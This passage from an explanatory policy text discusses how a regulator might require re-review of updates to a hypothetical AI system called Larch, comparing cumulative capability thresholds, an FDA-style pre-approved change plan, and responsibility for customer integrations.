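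Requiring a new review only for significant changes would reduce the work but could miss gradual ones. If the threshold were a 10% increase in capability over the previous version, the company could make Larch 3% more capable every month without triggering a review. After a year, Larch would be about 43% more capable than the version that passed (1.03¹²). The law should compare each update with the certified version instead of the previous one. Larch would then need a new review after the fourth update, when the total increase reached 12.6%.

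The FDA has a promising method for handling changes to medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Under a similar rule, Larch's maker could get advance approval for security fixes and stronger filters, provided it repeated a fixed set of tests after each change. New tools, greater autonomy or weaker monitoring would still need a full review.

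Such a plan covers only changes the developer can predict and control. The developer could block unapproved tools on its own service, but it may not be able to tell whether a customer's software passes Larch's answers to another system that acts on them. Regulators could make business customers responsible for those connections, although a small company might not know it had created a risk.
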